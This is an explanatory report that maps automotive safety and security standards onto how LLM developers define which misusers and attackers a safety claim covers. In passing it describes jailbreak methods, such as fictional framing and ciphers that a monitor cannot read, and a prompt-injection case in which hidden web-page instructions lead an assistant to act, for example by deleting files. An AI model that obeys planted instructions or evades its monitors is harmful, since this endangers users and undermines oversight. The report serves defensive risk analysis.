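# Using automotive misuse and attack standards to state which attackers an AI safety claim covers

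## What car safety standards and AI safety claims each cover

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk is acceptable under stated conditions. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such claims when they release a model, and customers, auditors and regulators must then judge them. A model may refuse to tell a curious teenager how to grow a dangerous bacterium but still tell a microbiologist who spends a week rewording the question. A claim that a model is safe therefore means little without its attacker scope, which lists the attackers the claim covers and those it leaves out.

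Car makers faced a version of this problem earlier. A car can hurt people because a part breaks, its software misjudges the road, the driver stops paying attention, or someone hacks its electronics. Each risk requires a different kind of evidence, and the industry covers them in three standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes all three, one of them jointly with the engineering association SAE International.

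### Three standards for one car

ISO 26262 covers faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It adapts IEC 61508, a general industrial standard. The current edition of its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause part of a system to fail. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 look for random hardware failures and for systematic errors in the design or code. They assume the function would be safe if it worked as specified.

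It is fair to assume that an airbag is safe if none of its parts are faulty, but not that a self-steering car is, since a camera can work perfectly and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into incomplete requirements, such as when nobody specified what the car should do at an unusual road sign, and technical limitations, such as when the sensor cannot reliably recognize the sign. ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road while an assistance system steers, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

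ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, covers attacks on a vehicle's systems. Engineers who use it assess how an attacker could reach those systems, what damage would follow, and how easy the attack would be.

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead of it, and the car behind runs into it. The injuries are the same whatever made the car brake, but the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 applies if a short circuit in the radar unit produced a false signal. ISO 21448 applies if nothing broke but the emergency braking system mistook a road sign for a vehicle ahead, an example ISO gives. ISO/SAE 21434 applies if somebody sent the brakes a forged command. The manufacturer needs different evidence for each cause, because component failure rates will not help with the road sign and a million kilometres of test driving will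 not help much with the forged command.

ISO sets out the whole division in a table in the introduction to ISO 21448, here in shortened form.

| Cause of the hazardous event | Standards that cover it |
|---|---|
| Faults in electrical or electronic systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, including those of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the controls and displays, leaving the user confused, overloaded or inattentive | ISO 21448; a European statement of principles on such interfaces |
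| The technology itself, such as eye damage from a laser sensor | Specific standards, such as IEC 60825 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448; ISO 26262 |
| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, other vehicles' communications, external systems | ISO 21448; ISO 20077; ISO 26262; IEC 61508 |
| Surroundings, such as weather, other users and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448; ISO 26262; several specialised standards |

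Both safety standards cover foreseeable misuse, which makes sense because a driver's inattention can lead to a crash as readily when a sensor is broken as when it is badly specified. Only a separate standard covers attacks.

The table has no row for what ISO calls feature abuse, "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which the scope of ISO 21448 excludes. The nearest row is the one for attacks, but it concerns security vulnerabilities, and a driver who steers a working car into a crowd exploits none. This gap may not matter much for cars, since criminal law deals with that driver and few people would blame the car. But it matters a lot for language models, because much of the harm that developers fear would come from people who use the same text box as every other customer to ask for something the developer forbids.

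### Hazard, risk and what counts as foreseeable

ISO 21448 borrows most of its vocabulary from ISO 26262, and the borrowed terms are narrower than their everyday meanings. In ISO 26262, "harm" covers harm to people but not damage to property. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) contrasts this restriction with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide for writing safety standards. Anyone who applies the method to a chatbot has to decide early whether to keep this definition, because under it a model that helps a fraudster empty a bank account has caused no harm.

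A hazard is a potential source of harm. ISO 26262 adds that the harm must come from "malfunctioning behaviour". ISO 21448 changes "malfunctioning" to "hazardous", so its definition also covers a car that is dangerous even when it does exactly what its designers specified. Language models need the wider definition too. A model that writes a recipe for a poison on request is producing fluent, relevant text, as its developer trained it to do, rather than failing the way a fuse fails.

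Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Both standards define unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition gives no number, so engineers have to set an acceptance criterion, either a number or some other basis for comparison. ISO gives two examples. One is a tolerable accident rate, in kilometres per accident, derived from traffic statistics. The other compares an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind, which drivers already cope with. Both rely on long experience of ordinary driving. Nobody has a comparable record of people using chatbots that can discuss virology, so a developer who calls a model's risk acceptable has to justify the criterion as well as the measurement.

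The last borrowed term is "reasonably foreseeable". The 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262 (definition 3.120) defines it as technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate, and a note adds that expected misuse is a sub-class of what is reasonably foreseeable. Falling asleep in a car that steers itself meets both conditions. Behaviour can meet the definition without being sensible or legal, so a common mistake is still reasonably foreseeable even if the manufacturer forbids it in the manual.

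Malicious acts can be "reasonably foreseeable". Car theft has a measurable rate. People try to talk chatbots out of their rules every day, and a developer can count these attempts in its own logs. If foreseeability were the only test, a SOTIF analysis of a language model would have to include many attackers. ISO 21448 excludes them because it does not count use intended to cause harm as "misuse".

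### How engineers rate a hazard

The best-known rating method in car safety comes from Part 3 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which covers the concept phase. Engineers first define the system they are studying, then list its hazards and the driving situations in which each could do damage. They rate each combination of hazard and situation, called a hazardous event. Kugler Maag, an automotive consultancy, gives the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road in the dark.

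Each hazardous event gets three ratings:

- Severity is how badly people could be hurt, on a scale from S0 to S3.
- Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, from E0 to E4.
- Controllability is whether the people involved could still avoid the harm by reacting in time. They can include passengers and bystanders as well as the driver.

If the headlights fail on a dark country road, severity is high because the car may leave the road at speed. Exposure is moderate for most drivers, who use such roads only on some evenings. Controllability depends on the bend, since a driver on a straight stretch can brake in a line but one halfway round a corner may have no time. The same failure at noon would get a very low rating, which is why engineers rate the hazard together with the driving situation rather than the hazard alone.

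The engineers use the three ratings together to determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which ranges from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. The level determines which of the standard's requirements apply to the system, so a high level means the manufacturer must spend a lot on redundancy and testing. The engineers also write a safety goal for the event, which later design work has to meet. They cannot assume a perfect driver while doing this, because the table in ISO 21448 puts reasonably foreseeable misuse under ISO 26262 as well.

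Exposure measures how often a dangerous situation arises by chance, over many drivers and trips, so it is not a valid rating when an attacker can create the situation deliberately. Someone who wants a crash can choose the dark bend, and if the lights have a weakness that shows only once in ten million kilometres, they can look for it and trigger it. An attacker can also reduce controllability by picking the moment when the driver has least time to react. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore rates attack feasibility instead, which is how easily an attacker could carry out the attack.

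### Safety claims about language models

Engineers usually support a safety claim with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. They were using safety cases, and limiting what each one covers, before modern AI. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a British defence standard, DefStan 00-56, limits a safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". For example, a safety case for a delivery van on city streets does not cover the same van on a mountain track.

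*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a worked safety case for a machine-learning component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. The paper leaves out security because SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes "antagonistic attacks". One sentence is enough to establish that the safety case covers no attackers, including someone who tries to fool the detector with a specially printed jacket. Few statements about chatbots could be that brief, because few people would accept a public chatbot with no protection against attackers. The developer has to cover some attackers and admit that others are out of reach, and it is difficult to decide which attackers belong in each group.

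The evidence in such a case is largely about safeguards, the measures that stop or deter malicious use of a model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, run monitoring software that reads conversations and blocks some of them, and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should have blocked. The user might present the request as a scene in a novel, or write it in a cipher that the model can read but the monitor cannot. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. It worries developers more than a one-off trick because once one skilled person finds it, thousands of unskilled people can copy it.

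All safeguards are stronger against some people than others. Refusal training may be enough to stop a user who asks once, plainly, and gives up. Account bans deter a customer who has something to lose but do little to stop someone with stolen payment cards. If a developer reports that a model refused 99 of 100 harmful requests, the result applies to those requests and the people who wrote them. If office staff wrote them in an afternoon, we learn very little from the result about how the model would hold up against a funded team with six months. The percentage alone does not show which kind of attacker the test represented. The same distinction exists in car safety between headlights that fail by chance and headlights that someone makes fail on purpose.

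### Two meanings of "misuse"

Car engineers and AI developers both promise to deal with misuse, but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the word for cases where a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. ISO 21448 excludes this intent to harm from its definition of misuse, and the typical misuser under that standard is a driver who is overconfident or half asleep.

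This confusion could undermine a safety case. Suppose a developer writes that it has "analysed all reasonably foreseeable misuse" of a model. A reviewer from the car industry would expect a study of users who are careless or trust the model too much, and might assume that a separate security document covers criminals. A reviewer from an AI laboratory would expect this analysis to cover criminals. Both could approve the claim even though the work each expected might be in neither document.

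This report uses two terms to avoid confusion over the word "misuse". Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could expect, by someone who does not mean to cause harm. Malicious use is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, which AI developers usually call "misuse".

The line between misuse and attack is easier to state than to apply. For example, three people might use the same chatbot. A father asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, gets a wrong but confidently worded answer, and gives the child that dose. A student pastes in a jailbreak from an internet forum to see whether the model will explain how to make nerve gas, then posts a screenshot of the answer and does nothing more with it. A third person has found the same forum and wants to make nerve gas.

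## Separating mistaken use from deliberate harm

Whether the father who gave his child the wrong dose misused the chatbot depends on what its developer offers it for. If the developer offers it as a source of medical advice, he used it as intended, and the wrong answer is a shortcoming of the product. If the developer offers it for drafting letters and says so, he used it for something outside its purpose. He did the same thing in both cases, so the developer has to write down what the model is for before anyone can distinguish misuse from attack, or either of them from ordinary use.

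### Fixing the intended use

ISO defines a car's intended functionality as its "specified functionality". For automated driving it adds the operational design domain (ODD), the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These can concern place, time, surroundings or the car itself, such as its speed or what its sensors can detect. ISO notes that "designed" means "specified", so the ODD covers only the conditions the manufacturer wrote down, which may be narrower than those the car can handle. For example, a driving assistant specified only for motorways is outside its ODD on any city street, even if it handles most of them well.

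ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of Guide 51, defines intended use as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, if there is no such information, "generally understood patterns of usage". A chatbot therefore has an intended use even if its developer publishes no statement of purpose. If millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms and the developer has said nothing on the subject, medical questions are part of its intended use.

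Whether a use counts as misuse also depends on whose intention applies. ISO 21448 defines misuse (definition 3.17) as "usage in a way not intended by the manufacturer or the service provider", and for language models the manufacturer and the service provider are often two companies with different intentions. Suppose a laboratory trains a model and allows medical questions, and a furniture shop uses the model to build an assistant that answers customers' questions about sofas. A customer who asks the assistant about chest pain departs from the shop's intention but not from the laboratory's. Unless the safety claim specifies which statement of purpose it relies on, each company may assume that the other has studied the case.

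### Direct and indirect misuse

The notes below definition 3.17, which contain most of its substance, divide misuse into two kinds by how it contributes to the harm.

Direct misuse helps cause the dangerous behaviour. In ISO's example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. ISO counts the driver's act as a possible triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that sets off a hazardous reaction. The act may be only part of that condition, since the same misuse on a street with no stop sign might cause no incident.

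Indirect misuse does not change what the system does, but it makes the result harder to control or the injuries worse. ISO gives the example of a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free motorway assistant steers. The assistant has known trouble perceiving the road and can make a steering error whether or not the driver is awake, but an alert driver could correct it. Another example is a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt while the car drives itself.

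The two kinds need different remedies. A manufacturer can prevent direct misuse by blocking the function when the car's map shows that it has left the motorway. This doesn't help if the driver falls asleep, so the car also needs a camera to detect that and an alarm to wake them. Similarly, the shop can make its sofa assistant decline medical questions and give the customer an emergency number. If the father is using a chatbot meant to discuss medicine, the developer has to make the answers more accurate or get him to check the dose on the packet.

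ISO works through a case of indirect misuse in which harm occurs only if the assistant steers wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the camera monitoring the driver misses the inattention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steering goes wrong once in 10,000 hours, the driver is inattentive for one hour in 20, and the camera misses one lapse in ten. If the three are independent, they coincide about once in two million hours (10,000 × 20 × 10). They may well be linked, because drivers doze at night, when cameras also work least well, but engineers can measure each number and look for such links. Like the exposure rating in ISO 26262, the calculation does not apply to an attacker, who would arrange for all three to coincide.

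ISO classifies an act as misuse whether or not the car prevents it. Switching the system on outside its operational design domain (ODD) is direct misuse even if the car can detect its location and block activation, and sleeping is indirect misuse even if a monitor wakes the driver. An AI developer who follows this rule must keep a misuse in the analysis even if a filter blocks it. The analysis then lists the filter as the measure against that misuse, and someone has to show that the filter works.

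One of ISO's notes lists overconfidence in the system as a cause of misuse. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of international rules for approving driver assistance systems, states that the better the system is, the more likely the driver is to trust it and the less closely the driver supervises it. The rules therefore require the car to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, to give warnings, and to stop if the driver does not respond. They also note that this monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered. Chatbot developers face the same difficulty, because a box that users tick to confirm they have checked an answer does not show whether they checked it.

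### What the definition leaves out

The first note to definition 3.17 excludes from misuse both deliberate alterations to the system and use of the system "with the intention to cause harm". Other deliberate behaviour can still count as misuse. The passenger who unbuckles the seat belt does it on purpose, and the driver who turns on the motorway function in town usually does too. Both cases remain within SOTIF because these people want comfort or convenience and have not altered the car.

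The standard's scope clause draws the line differently. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary specification that the 2022 standard replaced, limited feature abuse to intentional alteration of the system's operation. In 2022 ISO widened the term to any deliberate action that clearly violates the intended use, and kept the exclusion of alterations in the notes on misuse. Only the current wording covers a driver who uses an unmodified car as a weapon.

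The wider wording overlaps with ISO's own examples of misuse. Suppose a driver has read in the manual that the assistant is for motorways only and turns it on in town anyway. The driver is deliberately and clearly violating the intended use. This counts as feature abuse under the scope clause, which puts it outside the standard, but as direct misuse under the second example in definition 3.17, which puts it inside. The word "clearly" may be meant to keep such cases inside the standard, but ISO does not explain how clear a violation has to be. ISO has listed the 2022 standard for revision, so the wording may change again. Until then, a safety case that relies on the term "feature abuse" should state which reading it uses.

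The exclusion of harmful intent does not come from Guide 51. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), the previous edition, already told committees to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" alongside intended use. The 2014 edition defines this as use that the supplier did not intend "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour". A note includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities, and the definition makes no exception for people who mean harm. It was probably written with accidents in mind, but read literally it also covers breaking into a house with a crowbar, since people predictably use crowbars that way.

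Other sources draw the line differently. Medical device makers use nearly the same definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and ISS's *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a glossary entry from the Serbian standards institute, adds that such misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". But medical standards also recognize "abnormal use", which, according to the consultancy Johner Institute, includes sabotage, gross negligence and intentional disregard of safety information. Johner Institute gives the example of a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator. UNECE wants driver assistance systems to guard against foreseeable "misuse or abuse" and, unlike ISO, does not exclude abuse. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, uses "abuse" for driving by someone incapable of taking over when needed, which would include a drunk driver. The EU's AI Act also defines reasonably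 foreseeable misuse.

A safety claim that covers foreseeable misuse therefore has to specify which definition it uses. Even then, the standards can leave a lot uncovered between them, as two cases from the road show.

### A weight on the steering wheel

Tesla's driver assistance system, Autopilot, warns drivers when it does not detect their hands on the steering wheel. A company sold a device called the Autopilot Buddy to stop the warnings. According to the car news site Electrek, it cost $199 and was a weight that fitted on the wheel and made the sensor register a hand. In June 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and told it to certify that all US marketing, sales and distribution had ended (NHTSA, 2018).

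The driver who buys the weight wants to be left alone and does not intend to hurt anyone, so the exclusion for harmful intent does not apply. Whether the weight alters the system is arguable, because it changes what the sensor reports but not the wiring or software. The 2022 wording on feature abuse fits better, because the driver has bought a product whose only purpose is to defeat a safety check. On the most natural reading, SOTIF does not cover this driver.

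SOTIF may still cover the weakness that the driver exploits. ISO counts the inability to detect or prevent foreseeable indirect misuse as a functional insufficiency, and a sensor that cannot tell a weight from a hand has this insufficiency. A sleeping driver whose knee rests against the wheel might fool the same sensor by accident. An engineer who replaces the sensor with a camera to fix the accidental case also stops the weight from working, but not the devices that people will design to fool the camera.

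*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021) does not clearly settle whether the driver who uses the weight is an attacker. It defines an attacker as anyone who carries out an attack path, whatever their motive, and an attack path as a set of deliberate actions that realize a threat scenario. A threat scenario is a potential cause of damage through the compromise of something worth protecting, such as the integrity of a signal. The weight arguably compromises the integrity of the hand signal. But the compromise in that definition happens "in order to realize a damage scenario", which is not the driver's aim. An explanatory clause also describes the analysis as a study of actors "with malicious intent", which the driver lacks. A security team might therefore include the weight if it used the definition of an attacker, but would exclude it if it used the explanatory clause.

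NHTSA regulates aftermarket equipment, so it could act against the seller without settling any of this. A later recall pressed Tesla to strengthen its checks on drivers.

### A truck in a crowd

In December 2016 a man drove a truck into a Christmas market in Berlin and killed 12 people. The truck was working properly and he exploited no security vulnerability, so neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/SAE 21434 applies. SOTIF excludes the case both because he meant to cause harm and because he deliberately violated the truck's intended use. A truck maker could comply with all three standards without considering such a driver.

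The truck's automatic brakes appear to have helped in Berlin. The German broadcaster DW cited an investigation by German media which found that the truck stopped after 70 to 80 metres because the brakes had engaged. Engineers developed such brakes for drivers who fail to react in time, and nobody had to show beforehand that they would work against a deliberate attacker. They may have saved many lives, but a safety case could not have relied on them to stop an attack, because an attacker who knew about the brakes could have looked for a way to override them.

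Malicious use of a language model often resembles the truck more than the forged brake command. For example, a man who wants to frighten a former partner asks a chatbot for a letter that will do it, and the model writes a persuasive letter, as it does for everyone else. There may be no vulnerability to patch, and a security review that checked only for stolen data and hijacked servers would find nothing wrong.

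The comparison is limited because a chatbot's developer can do more to prevent deliberate harm than a truck maker can. A truck has no information about why somebody is steering towards a crowd, whereas a chatbot receives the request in words, sometimes with the purpose stated, and its developer can train it to refuse. People therefore expect more of the developer, and an exclusion as broad as ISO's would be hard to defend for a chatbot.

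### Sorting what people do with a language model

A developer can still use ISO's distinctions as long as the excluded behaviour goes into the attacker scope instead of dropping out of the safety case. Four questions, asked in this order, sort most cases:

1. Did someone other than the user deliberately plant the instruction that led to the harm? If so, it is an attack on the system, and the user may be one of its victims.
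2. Does the user mean to cause harm? If so, it is malicious use, even if the request was polite and broke no safeguard.
3. Did the user deliberately alter the model or defeat a safeguard? If so, it is feature abuse or an excluded alteration, even if the user meant no harm.
4. Did the user depart from the intended use in some other way? If so, it is foreseeable misuse, provided a developer could have expected it. It is direct if the departure helped to produce the bad output, and indirect if it only removed a check or made the harm worse.

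If the answer to all four questions is no, the person used the model as intended, and any harm is due to a shortcoming of the product. Malicious use is also feature abuse in ISO's terms, but it needs its own class here because developers and the public worry about it most.

The table applies the questions to eight behaviours. The assignments follow from the definitions but do not appear in any standard, and a reasonable developer could dispute one or two of them.

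| Behaviour | Test that decides it | Class | Closest case on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent acts on a wrong dose without checking it | Would the answer have been wrong for a careful reader too? Yes | Foreseeable misuse, indirect | Driver asleep under a hands-free assistant |
| A customer asks a furniture shop's assistant about chest pain and gets bad advice | Did leaving the stated purpose help to produce the bad answer? Yes | Foreseeable misuse, direct | Motorway assistant switched on in a town |
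| An office worker lets a model send emails and approves each one unread | Was the user supposed to catch the errors? Yes | Foreseeable misuse, indirect | Driver looking at a phone |
| A student uses a jailbreak to see what happens | Did the user defeat a safeguard on purpose, without meaning harm? Yes | Feature abuse | Weight on the steering wheel |
| A hobbyist downloads a model and retrains it so that it stops refusing | Did the user change the system itself? Yes | Excluded alteration | Owner who rewires the hand sensor |
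| A man openly asks for a letter to terrify a former partner | Does the user mean harm? Yes | Malicious use, with no safeguard defeated | Truck driven into a crowd |
| A poisoner poses as a safety inspector to get a recipe | Does the user mean harm, and does the lie serve to get past a safeguard? Yes to both | Malicious use, with an attack path through the safeguard | Truck driven into a crowd after its driver has disabled the brakes |
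| A stranger hides instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page carries them out | Did someone other than the user plant the instruction? Yes | Attack on the system | Forged command to the brakes |

Some of these assignments depend on details that are easy to change. If the developer advertises the chatbot as accurate enough to use without checking, the parent in the first row has not misused it. The last row requires a deliberate act, because ISO/SAE defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions. If a recipe site tells its readers to discard everything so far and start again, a badly designed assistant might take this as an order and delete its user's files. That would be a functional insufficiency rather than an attack, although the stranger exploited the same weakness. Fixing the weakness for one case probably helps with the other, but only tests with deliberately hostile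 pages can support a claim about attackers.

If a thirteen-year-old student pastes in a jailbreak on a dare, that is foreseeable misuse under Guide 51, because it is readily predictable and the guide specifically includes children's behaviour. Under ISO 21448, the same act is feature abuse. A developer whose product is popular in schools would do better to follow Guide 51.

A person who asks for a way to end their own life is harder to classify. ISO excludes use "with the intention to cause harm" without specifying who is harmed. Read literally, the phrase puts a suicidal user in the same class as a poisoner. That seems wrong, because the user is the person the developer most needs to protect. Such requests are also predictable and, for a widely used chatbot, frequent. I would not cover them only in a document about attackers, even if a strict reading of the definition required it.

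The student and the would-be poisoner at the end of the list of chatbot users may type the same words. The developer sees only those words, so a monitor cannot reliably answer the second question. The developer can still use the classification to decide which part of the safety case covers each kind of person. But the safeguard has to treat both people alike, and the evidence for it should come from testers who try as hard as the poisoner would. A safeguard that holds against the poisoner will usually hold against the student too. It does not help the father, who asks an innocent question and needs a correct answer.

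### A product without a narrow purpose

This sorting depends on the intended use, and a general-purpose model hardly has one. People use the same chatbot to plan holidays, debug software and interpret blood tests. Developers publish lists of forbidden uses, but these lists don't specify which other uses are intended.

ISO's levels of driving automation run from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, full automation. The operational design domain (ODD) is limited at levels 1 to 4 and "unlimited" at level 5. Nobody can take a level 5 car outside its ODD, so its maker can never blame a crash on the owner using it in the wrong place. Similarly, if a developer markets a model as suitable for any task, few bad answers can be attributed to direct misuse, and most count as shortcomings of the product.

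*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, proposed to solve this by borrowing the ODD for AI in general. Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risk without a defined domain. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

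The proposed domain has five categories:

- the application, such as health, law or finance
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system processes and those who supervise it
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race or disability
- assets, such as data, computing power and money

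Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination of categories. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns software that detects skin cancer. The hazard is that the training data did not properly represent some groups, and the trigger is the use of the software on non-white skin. The assessors record the application as health, the vector as training data and the protected characteristic as race. They rate the hazard's severity and frequency, here "critical" and "probable", choose measures to reduce it, and rate it again. They repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

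The method gives a developer something definite to write down, and it would have revealed the furniture shop's problem. Its weak point, as Khlaaf acknowledges, is estimating how often failures occur. Engineers know how often a relay fails, but how to determine the probability of failure in an AI system is an open problem, which the paper leaves to future work.

Khlaaf also defines safety as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security as preventing the world from harming the system. Under these definitions, the letter to the former partner is a safety problem because the model harms someone outside the system, whereas ISO 21448 would exclude it. Khlaaf's division suits language models better because it keeps the most feared cases inside the safety assessment and lets assessors treat a threat as one type of hazard. But the proposed list of users contains no attacker,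 and none of the three sample hazards involves a person who means harm, so an assessor could fill in every field of the template without asking who might attack.

Researchers have since developed the ODD in several directions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* addresses the problem of size.

Because nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, this 2026 paper recommends that tests cover the essential scenarios in the original design. It reports that researchers now describe complex domains with ontologies, which record how things relate, because tree-like lists of categories are too simple. Khlaaf's taxonomy is such a tree, so it may be too simple for conversation, which is at least as varied as traffic.

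*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the domain solely from data, for use in fields including aviation. This is attractive when nobody can write down the conditions in advance. For a chatbot, however, the obvious data are its logs, which record what people do with it, including things the developer forbids. A domain derived from them would describe actual use without showing which uses the developer intended.

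For models that act through software tools or robots, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds permission to the definition of the domain. If a robot is able to cross a crowded hospital corridor but barred from it at certain hours, the corridor is outside its domain during those hours. The system checks each plan against the domain and cuts back any that exceed it. If the robot acts outside the domain anyway, all the guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold. This definition is the most useful for stating which attackers a safety claim covers, because permission can depend on who is asking. For example, an AI laboratory assistant could be permitted to discuss dangerous compounds only with staff whose identity the employer has verified, and the safety claim could state that restriction.

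A developer can also limit what the product can do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents, such as the programming tool Claude Code, from domain-specific ones, which handle a fixed range of tasks with only the tools those tasks need. An airline's booking agent with no access to email cannot send threatening emails, whatever a user types. Unlike a sentence in the terms of use, this limit works against both careless and malicious users. Guide 51 likewise says that, for products in general, information for users must not replace safe design.

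The objections are partly commercial. Customers pay for general models because they can use them for many purposes, and assessing each use separately would be slow and expensive for a company whose customers find new uses every week. A laboratory that sells access to its model may not know what its customers have built. Uses can also be hard to verify, because a chatbot has no way to check that a question about toxins comes from a novelist comparable to the map a car can often use to check whether it is on a motorway.

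A well-defined domain also does not keep attackers out. A chemistry tutor for university students has a narrow purpose, but a question about how nerve agents act on the body falls within it, and so does each follow-up from a person patiently gathering harmful information one question at a time. The ODD limits what such a person can reach through the tutor, but it does not specify the person's skill, money or patience, and how strong the safeguards need to be depends on all three.

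## Rating attackers and setting the strongest one a design must resist

Cybersecurity engineers in the car industry convert the skill, money and patience an attack requires into points, because the three are hard to compare directly. They do this as part of threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the subject of clause 15 of ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer can then use the same scale to set the strongest attacker that a design must resist.

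### From a forged brake command to a risk value

Vicky's Page, a student's website, reproduces most of the 2021 text of the standard. Several examples in clause 15 concern a forged brake command, and together they show how the seven steps of a TARA connect.

Engineers first identify assets, which are things of value whose compromise could harm a road user. In the example, the asset is the stream of messages that controls the brakes, and the property to protect is its integrity, meaning that the messages are genuine and unaltered. The engineers also describe the damage a forged message would cause, which here is the same rear-end collision as in the earlier motorway example.

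Next, the engineers write threat scenarios. Each one gives the asset, the property that the attack would compromise, and the cause, which in this example is somebody sending fake messages over the car's internal network. A description of the attacker is optional. One suggested way to find threat scenarios is to look for malicious uses that result from "reasonably foreseeable misuse and/or abuse". A security team can therefore take the SOTIF team's list of misuses and ask what somebody could do with each of them on purpose. This is a useful way to connect the two standards, but a team can also comply by working from a generic checklist of threats.

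The engineers then rate the impact of the damage as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, the operation of the car and privacy. The safety scale follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, so S3, which includes fatal injuries, counts as severe. All four ratings concern road users, so a manufacturer that also wants to count damage to its own business has to add a category.

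Engineers then work out attack paths. In the example, the attacker breaks into the unit that connects the car to the mobile phone network, uses it to take over the gateway between the car's internal networks, and makes the gateway pass on a false braking request. Engineers can find such paths by reasoning backwards from the threat or forwards from known vulnerabilities. They rarely know enough early in development to be precise, so they update the paths as the design takes shape.

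Each path gets an attack feasibility rating, which runs from high for attacks that take little effort, through medium and low, to very low for attacks that take very high effort. Nobody estimates a probability, because an attacker chooses the path, which is also why exposure ratings were ruled out earlier. If three paths lead to the same forged command and two of them require a laboratory, the attacker will take the third. The standard therefore suggests giving a threat scenario the highest feasibility rating of any of its paths. *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) calls this the principle of the weakest link. A manufacturer who blocks the two difficult paths but leaves the easy one open has not reduced the rating.

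Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. Finally, the engineers decide whether to avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it with security controls, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it.

### Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment

ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies choose how to rate attack feasibility and offers three methods. The most detailed method adds up five factors to get the attack potential. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the example values from Annex G of the standard.

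| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

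A total of 0 to 13 points makes the feasibility high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The points measure difficulty, so a higher total means lower feasibility.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing a way to exploit it and carrying out the attack. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the levels that EVITA, an earlier research project on the security of in-car networks, used for the other factors. A proficient attacker is familiar with how the system's security behaves, while an expert also knows the algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. Restricted information circulates between organisations, such as a manufacturer and its suppliers, while information at the top level is known to a few individuals. The window of opportunity depends on how many targets the attacker needs access to,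 and for how long. An attacker can obtain specialized equipment without much trouble, but bespoke equipment has to be specially made.

"High" feasibility covers more attackers than the word suggests. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), written while the standard was still a draft, gives a high rating to an attack that takes an expert 14 days with standard equipment, public information and unlimited access. Under the standard's final values, the attack scores 10 points (4 for time and 6 for expertise), which still counts as high feasibility. So a manufacturer cannot conclude from a high rating that any amateur could carry out the attack.

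The scale also has a large gap. Increasing the attack time from one month to six adds 13 points, more than the difference between a layman and a team of experts. An attack that takes a layman five months scores 17 even if it needs nothing else.

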